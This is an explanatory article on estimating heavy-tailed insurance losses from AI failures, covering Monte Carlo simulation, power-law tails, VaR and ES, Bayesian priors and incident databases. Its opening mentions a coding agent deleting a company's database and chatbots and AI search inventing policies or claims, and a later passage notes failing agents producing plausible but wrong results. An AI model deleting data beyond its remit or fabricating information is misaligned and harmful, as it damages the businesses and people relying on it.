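# Estimating heavy-tailed losses from AI failures with Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian aggregation: how it is done and where the estimates are fragile

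## What a model of AI losses computes

AI failures cost money, such as when a chatbot promises a refund the company doesn't offer or a coding agent deletes a company's database. A model of AI losses estimates how much these failures will cost in an ordinary year and how likely a ruinous year is. Insurers need these estimates to set prices and decide how much capital to hold, and AI safety researchers want them to compare risks. Records of past AI failures are short, and the worst failures may not have happened yet, so both groups use two techniques. Monte Carlo simulation draws many random years from a model and estimates probabilities from the results. Bayesian aggregation uses a rule of probability to combine limited data with expert judgment, or to combine the judgments of several experts.

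The sums at stake in AI failures so far vary widely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, contrasts two cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, Google was sued because its AI search feature allegedly made up claims that cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

The running example is an invented insurer that has recorded 30 AI-related losses above $1 million in five years, or six a year. It has never recorded a loss above $1 billion and wants to know the chance of one next year. The $1 million line is the threshold above which the insurer treats losses as the tail of the distribution, and the 30 losses above it are called exceedances. The calculation does not use smaller losses.

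### Counts and sizes

Actuaries split the problem in two. Frequency is how many loss events happen in a year. Severity is how large one loss is, in money. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, presents the combination as the collective risk model, in which the year's total Z is a sum with a random number of terms:

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of events and each X is the size of one event. Separating them is useful because they can change for different reasons. Inflation, for instance, can raise severity without changing frequency. The frequency and severity of AI losses may also be diverging. Trout and colleagues estimate, from data they call noisy, that incidents per unit of AI usage fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the largest loss from a single incident appears to be growing.

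An exact formula for the distribution of Z seldom exists. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, a review written for banks that model losses from failed processes and systems, gives the Monte Carlo alternative:

1. Draw a number of events N from the frequency distribution.
2. Draw N sizes from the severity distribution.
3. Add them up and record the total.
4. Repeat, typically 100,000 times or more.

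The recorded totals approximate the loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total loss over a year. For the number of losses, modellers usually start with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. With an average of six losses a year, it gives a 16 percent chance of exactly six and an 8 percent chance of ten or more.

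The procedure assumes that the size of each loss does not depend on the sizes of the others or on the number of losses. But *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) found a significant negative association between the number and the size of insurance claims, and showed that ignoring it could bias an insurer's decisions. With AI, the more worrying dependence is a common-cause event, in which one failure, such as a fault in a widely used model, causes losses to many parties at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 percent of the enterprise market for the large models on which AI agents run. A bad year could therefore bring far more losses than a Poisson count allows.

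### Heavy tails

The answer to the insurer's question depends largely on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. With human heights, this happens very quickly. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, finds that the tallest man in the Guinness Book of Records, at 272 cm, is 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, at 57 cm. In the same paper, New York has at least 150,000 times the population of an American town with 52 inhabitants.

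A severity distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses become rarer only slowly, so that a few events dominate the total. Car repair costs have a fairly light tail. If 1,000 repair bills average $3,000, adding one of $60,000, about as bad as a repair gets, raises the average only to $3,057. But if the invented insurer's 30 AI losses average $3 million, adding one of $1 billion raises the average to $35 million.

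Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) illustrates the difference between thin and heavy tails with a thought experiment. If two people's heights add up to an unlikely 4.1 metres, the most probable split is 2.05 metres each. If two people's wealth adds up to $36 million, the most probable split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. Insurance depends on losses coming from many events rather than one, and Taleb concludes that nobody should write an uncapped policy where a catastrophe is possible. It is not yet settled whether AI losses are heavy-tailed, as wealth is. Trout and colleagues argue only that they could become so if little effort goes into controlling the extremes.

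The simplest heavy tail is a power law. Above a threshold L, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (x / L)^(−α)

where alpha (α) is the tail exponent. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail: at α = 2 a loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer, and at α = 1 it is only ten times rarer. Statisticians who fit extreme losses often quote the shape, xi (ξ), which is one divided by alpha; the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. Notation varies between authors. Newman attaches the letter alpha to a number one larger, so that Newman's 2.5 is 1.5 here.

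The yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion, which the insurer wants to know, depends strongly on alpha. At α = 1.5, a single loss has a 0.0032 percent chance of passing $1 billion, so with six losses a year the yearly chance is about 1 in 5,300. At α = 1, with the same six losses a year, it is about 1 in 170, roughly thirty times higher.

### Three years worked by hand

Suppose that α = 1.5. To draw a loss, a computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets x = L × u^(−1/α), which is Newman's recipe in the notation used here. A u of 0.5 gives a loss of $1.59 million, and a u of 0.008 gives $25 million. Three simulated years might come out like this:

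| Year | Events drawn | Sizes ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.14, 1.65, 2.18, 1.35 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.06, 1.49, 4.11, 1.23, 1.91, 2.45, 1.31 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.42, 2.01, 25.00, 1.19, 2.74, 1.03 | 33.4 |

Year 2 has the most events, but year 3 has the largest total, and a single loss accounts for three quarters of it. Under this model, a loss of $25 million or more occurs in about one year in 21, so the run in the table is slightly unlucky.

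At α = 1.5 the mean loss is $3 million, so the long-run average yearly total is six times that, $18 million. The average for the three years above is close to this, at $17.8 million, but only by luck, since it would be $9.4 million without the $25 million loss. A loss exceeds $1 billion only when u is below 0.0000316, which happens about 19 times in 100,000 simulated years. Dividing this count by 100,000 gives the estimate the insurer asked for.

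### Mean, volatility, VaR and ES

A loss distribution is too much to carry into a pricing meeting, so analysts reduce it to a few numbers. The obvious one is the expected loss, the average over all simulated years. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, considers it insufficient for anyone who is averse to risk and gives more weight to the extremes than an average does. Three other measures fill the gap:

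- Volatility is how much the total loss varies from year to year, and the usual measure of it is the standard deviation.
- Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that the total exceeds only with a stated small probability. Insurance regulators typically set capital by a loss of the kind expected once in 200 years.
- Expected Shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. Some authors call it conditional VaR, or CVaR.

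Two models can give the same mean loss and VaR but imply very different risks. Each column below lists the losses in 100 equally likely years, in millions of dollars.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary years | 10 each | 8 each |
| 5 bad years | 50 each | 50 each |
| 5 worst years | 60 each | four at 60, one at 240 |
| Mean | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| VaR (5 percent) | 50 | 50 |
| Volatility | 13.6 | 26.3 |
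| ES (worst 5 percent) | 60 | 96 |

Under either model, losses exceed $50 million in five years out of 100, and VaR doesn't measure how far they exceed it. An insurer that looked only at the mean and VaR would charge the same for both, and under model B it would eventually face a $240 million bill. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) repeats the standard criticism that VaR ignores the shape of the distribution beyond its cut-off. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank capital, moved its market-risk rules from VaR to ES in January 2016 for this reason. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prices cover for AI agents as the expected loss with a markup, plus a charge proportional to the ES of the worst 5 percent of cases.

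Heavy tails widen the gap between VaR and ES. In a power-law tail with index α, ES, the average loss above VaR, is α/(α − 1) times VaR, or three times VaR at α = 1.5 and eleven times at α = 1.1. The standard deviation has no finite value when α is 2 or less, though any finite simulation will still produce a number for it.

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The simulated years above took α = 1.5 as given. Running ten million of them instead of 100,000 would give a more precise answer for that alpha, but would not show whether 1.5 is the right value. Not knowing a model's true inputs is called parameter uncertainty, and it is separate from chance variation between years. Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a known chance of one in six and only the outcome of the throw is unknown, but if the die may be loaded, the chances are unknown too. Shevchenko's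 procedure assumes that the inputs are known, and he warns that the effect of not knowing them can be significant for rare, severe losses with little history. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe this weakness of Monte Carlo simulation as "garbage in, garbage out".

Bayesian statistics assigns probabilities to the possible values of unknown inputs. These probabilities are called the prior before the data are taken into account and the posterior afterwards. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying each value's prior probability by the probability of the observed data if that value were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

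Suppose the insurer thinks α is equally likely to be 1 or 1.5, and its next recorded loss exceeds $10 million. The probability of a loss that large is 10 percent if α = 1 and 3.2 percent if α = 1.5. Multiplying each prior probability by the matching figure and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 gives α = 1 a probability of 76 percent. The yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss, averaged over the two values, rises from about 1 in 320 to about 1 in 220. A second insurer starts with only 10 percent on α = 1 and sees the same loss. Its probability for α = 1 rises to 26 percent, and its estimate of the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss is about 1 in 590. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than two only because the insurers started with different priors.

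The term "Bayesian aggregation" covers two jobs. In the example, the insurer combined data with a prior. The other job is to combine several experts, by treating each expert's estimate as an imperfect measurement of the true value. Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, do both at once for a bank. For every possible value of a parameter, such as the yearly number of losses:

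posterior ∝ prior × probability of the bank's own losses × probability of the experts' estimates

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the result must be rescaled to make the probabilities total 1. The last factor requires a model of how experts err. Pooling, which combines experts' probabilities by a formula such as an average, needs no such model.

Lambrigger and colleagues take their prior from the losses of the whole banking industry. AI insurers have no equivalent because, as Xu and colleagues point out, histories of closed claims for AI agents do not yet exist. Insurers can instead use expert judgment, which Touzet and colleagues describe as the natural source of a prior when evidence is limited. They can also use a lookalike distribution, which a modeller takes from a similar risk with better records. In Perrier's example, AI-driven robots take over the picking of goods in a warehouse,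 and the modeller starts from the records of conventional picking machines and adds a small probability of an extreme failure.

For the experts' factor in the formula, Lambrigger and colleagues assume that the experts are right on average and that, given the true value, their errors are independent. AI specialists who have all read the same few incident reports probably do not make independent errors, and the formula would then count their shared evidence several times.

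## Gathering loss records and judging what they leave out

The incident reports that AI specialists have all read come mostly from a few public databases. An insurer with few claims of its own would start with the same databases and could add court records and whatever other insurers disclose about their claims. Unlike the invented insurer's 30 entries, most entries in these sources are not sums of money.

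### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes real-world harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report. Each incident gets a number, and the highest was 1828 by mid-November 2026.

The editors also search for incidents themselves, which affects the counts. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo and searched older local news for more. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

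The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the same reports by cause and type of harm, and to rate how severe the harm was. According to MIT, the model's output matches expert consensus about as well as two experts' judgments match each other. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents, with ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm.

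The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes a third approach by collecting news articles automatically in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Some of the difference arises because the monitor includes hazards, which need not have harmed anyone. One entry, the OECD's *AI and Blockchain in Finance* (2026), consists of experts' warnings that AI could destabilise markets.

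Some AI insurers keep records of lawsuits, such as the database Armilla describes in *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025). RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates incident reports, while intellectual property dominates US lawsuits. A loss tail fitted to one set would probably not fit the other.

### Ratings and news reports

The MIT ratings rank incidents but don't give their losses in money. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues count 1,166 incidents rated 1 and only ten rated 5. To estimate a tail exponent (alpha) from these counts, a modeller would have to decide how much money each step represents. If each step doubles the loss, a 5 costs 16 times as much as a 1, and since about one incident in 150 is rated 5, alpha is about 1.8. If each step multiplies the loss by ten, a 5 costs 10,000 times as much as a 1, and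 the same counts give an alpha of about 0.54, which implies an infinite mean loss. Nothing in the ratings favours either choice. Giudici and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the order of the ratings.

The language model's errors matter most at the top of the scale because there are few incidents there. If it mistook 1 percent of level 1 incidents for level 5, the number of level 5 incidents would more than double.

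News coverage also filters the records, because journalists write about what is unusual, which is not always what is expensive. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a Canadian woman who lost $14,000 to a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast. A company that quietly writes off $3 million after an AI agent misprices its stock may never appear there. A company may not notice such a failure because, as Trout and colleagues point out, a failing agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results.

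The invented insurer could use few of the entries directly. Of the first 122 titles in Atherton's May-to-July list, seven include a sum of money. Six of the sums, from about $2,000 to nearly $1 million, fall below the insurer's $1 million threshold. The seventh is $75 million in proceeds of scam networks that reportedly used an AI-powered platform, but the title does not show how much of that money AI helped to steal.

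### Claimed, agreed and paid

Lawsuits come with dollar figures, but these are the plaintiffs' claims. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for $110 million over its AI search results and claimed to have lost $24 million in sales in 2024, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025). The suit was still pending in July 2026, according to *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026). An insurer could record the case at $110 million, record it at $24 million, or leave it out until a court rules or the two sides settle.

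The effect on the tail depends on how the insurer estimates alpha. The usual formula for n losses above a threshold L is

α = n / [ln(x₁/L) + ln(x₂/L) + … + ln(xₙ/L)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. A very large loss adds far more to the bottom of the fraction than a small one does, and so pulls alpha down. Suppose the logarithms for the invented insurer's 30 losses add up to 20. Alpha is then 1.5, and the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1 in 5,300. Adding a suit like Wolf River's at $24 million lowers alpha to 1.34 and raises the chance to about 1 in 1,700. Adding it at $110 million gives 1.26 and 1 in 940. If the two sides settled for less than $1 million, the suit would fall below the threshold and the estimate would stay at 1 in 5,300.

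Trout and colleagues note that many cases settle out of court, which leaves the public record incomplete. Even when the sum is public, it can be unclear who pays it. For example, the AI developer Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the money as coming from Anthropic's own balance sheet, but EconoFact finds it unclear how much Anthropic will pay directly.

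Claims files also understate losses above the policy limit, because the insurer's payment stops there. CSIS puts the limits on specialist AI policies at no more than $25 million to $50 million per client. If a client with a $50 million limit loses $500 million, the insurer's file shows a payment of $50 million. Adding that payment to the invented record gives a yearly chance of 1 in 1,250 that a client loses more than $1 billion, while adding the full loss gives 1 in 570. Insurers should therefore record the client's full loss as well as their own payment.

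### Rising counts and few claims

Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in *Understanding AI risk* (2026). Eling's estimates of yearly growth range from 29.7 to 62.2 percent, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Over five years, the lower rate would multiply the count by 3.7 and the higher by 11. Eling cautions against reading these rates as actuarial estimates of loss. Underlying risk may have grown, but so did AI use, and reporting habits and database coverage changed too. An insurer would want to know the number of incidents per unit of use, which can't be calculated from a raw count.

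Insurers have seen little loss from AI so far. Allianz Commercial, the corporate insurance arm of Allianz, published a report on AI losses in November 2026. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, based on the company's claims data. Allianz Commercial is following some large cases, including accidents that plaintiffs blame on AI safety systems in vehicles and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI, and thinks these could cost the insurance industry about $100 million.

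Incident counts can rise while claims stay few, because many incidents never produce a commercial insurance claim. Atherton, for instance, files 25 of the 148 new entries under political and civic influence operations. Other losses do reach insurers but aren't labeled as AI losses. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" of cases in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. Staff may record such losses as cyber, product liability or crime claims. To count its past AI losses, an insurer would have to reread its old files in those categories.

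Allianz Commercial concludes that confirmed claims show only a small part of the problem. That may be right, but an insurer has a commercial interest in clients worrying about hidden risks. Its statement that confirmed claims are few deserves more trust because it goes against that interest.

### Checks on a record

Errors in a short list of losses can change the estimate severalfold, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Each row below makes one change to the invented insurer's original 30 losses.

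| Change to the invented record | Losses | Alpha | Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1.50 | 1 in 5,300 |
| One $20 million loss entered twice | 31 | 1.35 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Ten losses of $1.3 million missing | 20 | 1.15 | 1 in 710 |
| One $20 million loss not yet reported | 29 | 1.71 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Ten frauds of $1.3 million added | 40 | 1.77 | 1 in 25,000 |

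By early 2026 the AI Incident Database held more than 5,000 reports on about 1,360 incidents, so treating each report as a separate loss would count many events several times. Large losses get the most coverage and often involve several insurance policies, so duplicates tend to fall in the tail and make it look heavier. Merging databases adds more duplicates, since every incident in the MIT tracker is also in the AI Incident Database.

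The insurer also needs a rule for what counts as one loss. Prosecutors in Taipei say a romance scam ring used voice-cloning software to take about $28 million from more than 20,000 people. This could be counted as one loss of $28 million or as more than 20,000 losses averaging about $1,400, none of which would pass the threshold. A sensible rule is to use the definition of a single event in the insurer's own policies.

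**Missing small losses.** In the table, leaving out ten small losses makes a billion-dollar loss look more than seven times as likely. The remaining losses are larger on average, so the fitted tail is heavier, and the heavier tail outweighs the drop in frequency. The insurer can correct for this by raising the threshold to a level above which it believes it hears of every loss, but doing so discards much of the data. With an alpha of 1.5, only about 11 of the 30 losses would exceed $2 million.

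**Late reports.** Big claims usually take longest to settle, so the latest years of a record tend to lack their largest losses, which makes the tail look too light. Wolf River's claim concerns sales lost in 2024, and its cost was still unknown two years later. Public databases also lag. Atherton's 2026 list includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Actuaries normally correct for delay by looking at how claims from earlier years grew over time, but a five-year record of a new kind of loss provides little data for this.

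**Changes in definition.** Allianz Commercial's report sorts losses into four groups:

- In a direct AI loss, the system itself causes the harm, for example by giving wrong advice.
- In an AI-related loss, AI matters but the loss arises from wider business or legal problems, such as a company exaggerating what its AI can do.
- In an AI-accelerated loss, criminals use AI to commit fraud or cyberattacks.
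- In an AI-dependency loss, something else fails first, and reliance on AI makes the failure longer or more expensive.

An insurer that began counting AI-accelerated fraud halfway through its record might add ten small losses. As the table shows, the billion-dollar loss would then look almost five times less likely, although the largest risks had not changed. A single large case can have the opposite effect. The insurer could reasonably leave out Anthropic's settlement because it concerned how the company obtained books. If the insurer counted it at $1.5 billion, alpha would fall to 1.13 and the yearly chance would rise to 1 in 410. It is safer to apply one definition to every year and to fit each group separately where it has enough losses.

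The MIT export includes incidents from at least as far back as 2015, when the systems in use had little in common with today's AI agents. MIT also finds that between 2021 and 2025 the share of incidents from systems that were not capable or robust enough fell, while the share involving fraud and scams rose. For this reason, Trout and colleagues expect actuarial models of the most advanced AI to lag behind reality.

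A good overall fit can hide such a change. Suppose the invented insurer's first 15 losses came from a tail with an alpha of 2, and the last 15 came from one with an alpha of 1.2. All 30 together would still give an alpha of 1.5 and a chance of 1 in 5,300. At the current alpha of 1.2, with the same six losses a year, the chance is about 1 in 660. Splitting the record by date would reveal the difference, but it would leave only 15 losses for estimating the current alpha, and two groups of 15 could differ this much by chance.

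### Pooled and mandatory reporting

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database from public reports and their own claims. Each entry would give the estimated loss, the type of system and the model behind it, the kind of harm, the dates, the cause if known, and technical evidence such as logs. These fields would make most of the checks above much easier. A sum of money would replace the rating, and duplicates could be found from the dates and the names of those involved. The model would show whether an old incident still matters. Ten insurers with 30 separate losses each would also have 300 between them, which would cut the random error in alpha to about a third of what each would have alone.

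Insurers have historically kept claims data to themselves because they believe it helps them set better prices than their rivals. Trout and colleagues argue that competition between insurers, not US antitrust law, is the obstacle to pooling this data. They also argue that secret data about AI loses its value quickly, so insurers have less to gain by hoarding it. But shared data would go out of date just as fast, so a pool would help mainly by providing a larger number of recent losses, and a long archive would add less.

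CSIS wants the US government to build an AI incident database at its standards agency, NIST, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary safety reports from people in aviation. It calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on, because the database would supply the missing data on how often losses happen and how large they are. Voluntary reports can reveal causes and near misses that never reach a court or an insurer. They are weaker evidence about the frequency of losses or the tail, because the number of reports depends on who chooses to send one.

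Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations, and they cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients bury damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They therefore want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, as US securities rules do for cyber incidents. Mandatory disclosure could be more useful for tail estimates than a much larger voluntary database. If companies had to report every AI loss above $1 million, and complied, insurers would have a complete record above that threshold. A rule that defined severity by deaths or disrupted services would leave gaps in the record of financial losses.

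The EU's AI Act already requires reporting of severe incidents involving high-risk systems. But Trout and colleagues expect that much of the data will be visible only to regulators, so insurers will gain little from it unless regulators publish at least the number of incidents and the sums lost.

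## Estimating how often failures happen when few have been seen

Even a complete loss record may contain none of the losses that matter most. Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives the invented insurer six losses a year above $1 million, which is a reasonable estimate. For losses above $1 billion, the same method gives zero, so an insurer relying on it would charge nothing to cover them.

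### Combining a count with a prior

Bayesian statistics avoids an estimate of zero by starting from a prior. In the standard model, the number of events in t years follows a Poisson distribution with an unknown yearly rate λ. The prior for λ is a gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers. Two parameters, a and b, determine its shape, and its mean is a/b.

The prior is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and the probability of n events in t years is proportional to λ^n × e^(−tλ). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, so the exponents add up. The posterior is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + t in place of b. Its mean is

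posterior mean = (a + events) / (b + years)

The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of *a* events in *b* years. A modeller can judge a prior by asking whether existing knowledge is as informative as that record would be.

Modellers who don't want to claim any knowledge of the rate commonly use one of two priors. *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements* (2016) describes both as limiting cases of the gamma family. The flat prior (a = 1, b close to 0) treats every rate as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5, b close to 0) comes from a rule designed to give the same answer whether the modeller works with the yearly rate or the average gap between events. For the insurer's 30 losses in five years, the flat prior gives 6.2 a year and the Jeffreys prior 6.1, so the choice hardly matters here.

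### Four years without a catastrophe

Suppose the insurer calls any loss above $1 billion a catastrophe and ignores its first year because the AI systems of that time were too different. That leaves four years with no catastrophe. The table adds a third prior, Gamma(1, 100), which is equivalent to having seen one catastrophe in 100 earlier years. An insurer might choose it after looking at the history of an older technology.

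| Prior | Posterior mean per year | Chance of a catastrophe next year | Rate that λ is below with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.25 | 20% | 0.75 |
| Jeffreys | 0.125 | 11% | 0.48 |
| Gamma(1, 100) | 0.0096 | 0.95% | 0.029 |

The posterior means differ 26-fold across the three rows, although the data are identical. The flat and Jeffreys priors now give means that differ by a factor of two, compared with 2 percent when there were 30 losses.

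None of the priors is neutral. The flat prior gives nine times as much weight to rates between one and ten catastrophes a year as to rates between zero and one, which is implausible. Gamma(1, 100) strongly favours low rates. Its mean was 0.01 before the data and is 0.0096 afterwards, so the prior almost entirely determines the estimate. An insurer that used it would need to justify the 100 years of observation it assumes.

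Being sure that catastrophes are possible doesn't help either. *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) suggests setting *a* slightly above 1 when there is good reason to rule out a rate of zero. With *a* = 1.1 and *b* close to 0, the estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.275, so nearly all of it still comes from the flat prior.

The insurer's first estimates, 1 in 5,300 a year at an alpha of 1.5 and 1 in 170 at an alpha of 1, get around the zero count by extrapolating from all 30 losses. But they depend heavily on alpha, which is uncertain, and a Bayesian modeller needs a prior for the shape ξ as well. Four quiet years can't show which alpha is right, because they are very likely under both.

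### The rule of three

A modeller who wants to avoid priors can work out which rates are implausible after four years without an event. If the true rate is λ events a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4λ). This is 5 percent when λ is about 0.75, so 0.75 events a year is the upper 95 percent limit on the rate. When no events have been seen, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the amount of exposure, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when reading reports of operations with no complications.

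The rule means only that four years without a failure would have had at most a 5 percent chance of happening if the rate were 0.75 a year or higher. It does not imply that 0.75 is a likely value. Saying that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.75 would require a prior. As the table shows, that statement is true under the flat prior, but under Gamma(1, 100) the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.029.

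The medical version of the rule requires at least 30 patients, but the insurer can use the rule without 30 years of data by counting days instead of years. Its four years contain 1,461 days, and 3/1,461 a day is again 0.75 a year. To lower the limit to 1 in 170 a year, the insurer would need 510 years without a catastrophe, at constant risk.

An upper limit is a poor best estimate. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson instead propose 2/(5n) when n trials have produced no event, which approximates the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. For the insurer, this gives 0.1 a year, close to the Jeffreys figure. They also warn that combining several upper limits compounds the pessimism. If the insurer lists ten kinds of AI catastrophe, none of which has happened in four years, adding up ten limits of 0.75 gives 7.5 catastrophes a year.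 But because none of the ten has happened, the limit for all of them together is still 0.75.

The rule also assumes that the insurer would have noticed a catastrophe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they trust a count of zero. An insurer would be unlikely to miss a billion-dollar loss, but it might not recognise that AI played a part. If it would have recognised only half of all AI catastrophes as AI losses, its four years count as two and the limit doubles to 1.5 a year.

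In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for one belief instead of a full prior. Their method then finds the most pessimistic answer that any prior consistent with that belief could give. They apply it to how far self-driving cars must travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than humans needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10 percent sure needs 476 million.

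The invented insurer could use the same method. If it is 50 percent sure that catastrophes happen no more than once in 100 years, then after four years without a catastrophe it can be only 59 percent sure that they happen no more than once in 10 years.

### Growing use

So far each year has counted equally, but AI use has grown quickly, and more use gives more chances for failure. Suppose the insurer's clients used 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of AI over the four years and will use 16 next year. The record then covers 15 units without a catastrophe, so the upper limit is 3/15, or 0.2 per unit. For next year's 16 units, the upper limit is 3.2 catastrophes, more than four times the 0.75 that came from counting years, because next year will have more use than the past four years combined.

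The posterior changes in the same way. With a flat prior on the rate per unit, the chance of at least one catastrophe next year rises from 20 percent to 52 percent.

Growth in use also affects the forecast of ordinary losses. If the first year, which the insurer ignored for catastrophes, had half a unit of use, the 30 losses above $1 million came from 15.5 units. At the same rate per unit, next year would bring 31 such losses instead of six, and at an alpha of 1.5 the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion would be about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 5,300. The insurer can check whether the rate per unit was constant by looking at its yearly loss counts, which it could not do with a record of no events. If the rate was constant, losses should have roughly doubled each year, as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15. If they came at a steady six a year, the risk per unit halved every year and six is still a sensible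 forecast.

The hard part of estimating a failure rate is measuring how much the system is used. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report both their collisions and the miles they drive, so it is one of the few places with a proper denominator for an AI risk. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the self-driving entries in the AI Incident Database. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's raw counts were flat while incidents per million miles fell, though by little enough that the decline could be chance.

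The comparison also showed that the database's monthly totals barely tracked the state's collision totals. The correlation was 0.12, and allowing for late reporting did not help much. Deepfake use has no reported measure like mileage, so Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the number of programmers who had bookmarked the main deepfake tools on GitHub. They present the result as describing how incidents are reported, not the level of risk.

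### When the risk per unit changes

The calculation with 16 units assumes that a unit of use is as risky next year as in the first year. The best-known attempt to test this for AI is the incident-to-usage index by Trout and colleagues, who used it to estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025.

They built two indices and divided one by the other. The incident index averages four series:

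- entries about generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database
- lawsuits over such systems, mostly in the US
- OpenAI's disclosures, such as complaints received under EU law and child-safety reports
- Anthropic's disclosures, such as banned accounts and child-safety reports

The usage index averages Gemini users, ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on model access, with spending counted twice. Most series start at 1 in 2023, though some have no data for that year. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 0.196.

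Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio, leaving out one series at a time. It fell in every case, ranging from 0.11 without ChatGPT users to 0.31 without the AI Incident Database. When they left out two series, it fell in 35 of 36 cases. The exception kept only the two companies' disclosures, which lack most of the data for 2023.

These tests show that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but they can't detect errors that several series share. Some of the stated biases would make AI look safer than it is. News outlets may report fewer AI failures as AI becomes routine, and newer models process far more text for the same task, which inflates measured use. Other biases would make AI look more dangerous, because the companies' figures include harm they prevented and rise when a company gets better at catching misuse. Most of the data also concerns consumers, while insurers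 mainly cover businesses, and three yearly points are too few for a statistical trend.

One comparison uses only OpenAI's figures. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 percent. The full index fell by an average of 56 percent a year over two years. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than its size. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and benefits if clients and investors think the agents are becoming safer. But the same report argues that AI agents are becoming harder to insure, which goes against that interest.

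The table shows how much the assumption matters for the insurer's four quiet years.

| Yearly growth in use | Risk per unit of use | Upper limit on next year's catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Constant | 0.75 |
| Doubles | Constant | 3.2 |
| Doubles | Falls 56% a year | 0.55 |
| Doubles | Doubles each year | 9.0 |
| Grows 4.4-fold | Falls 56% a year | 3.0 |

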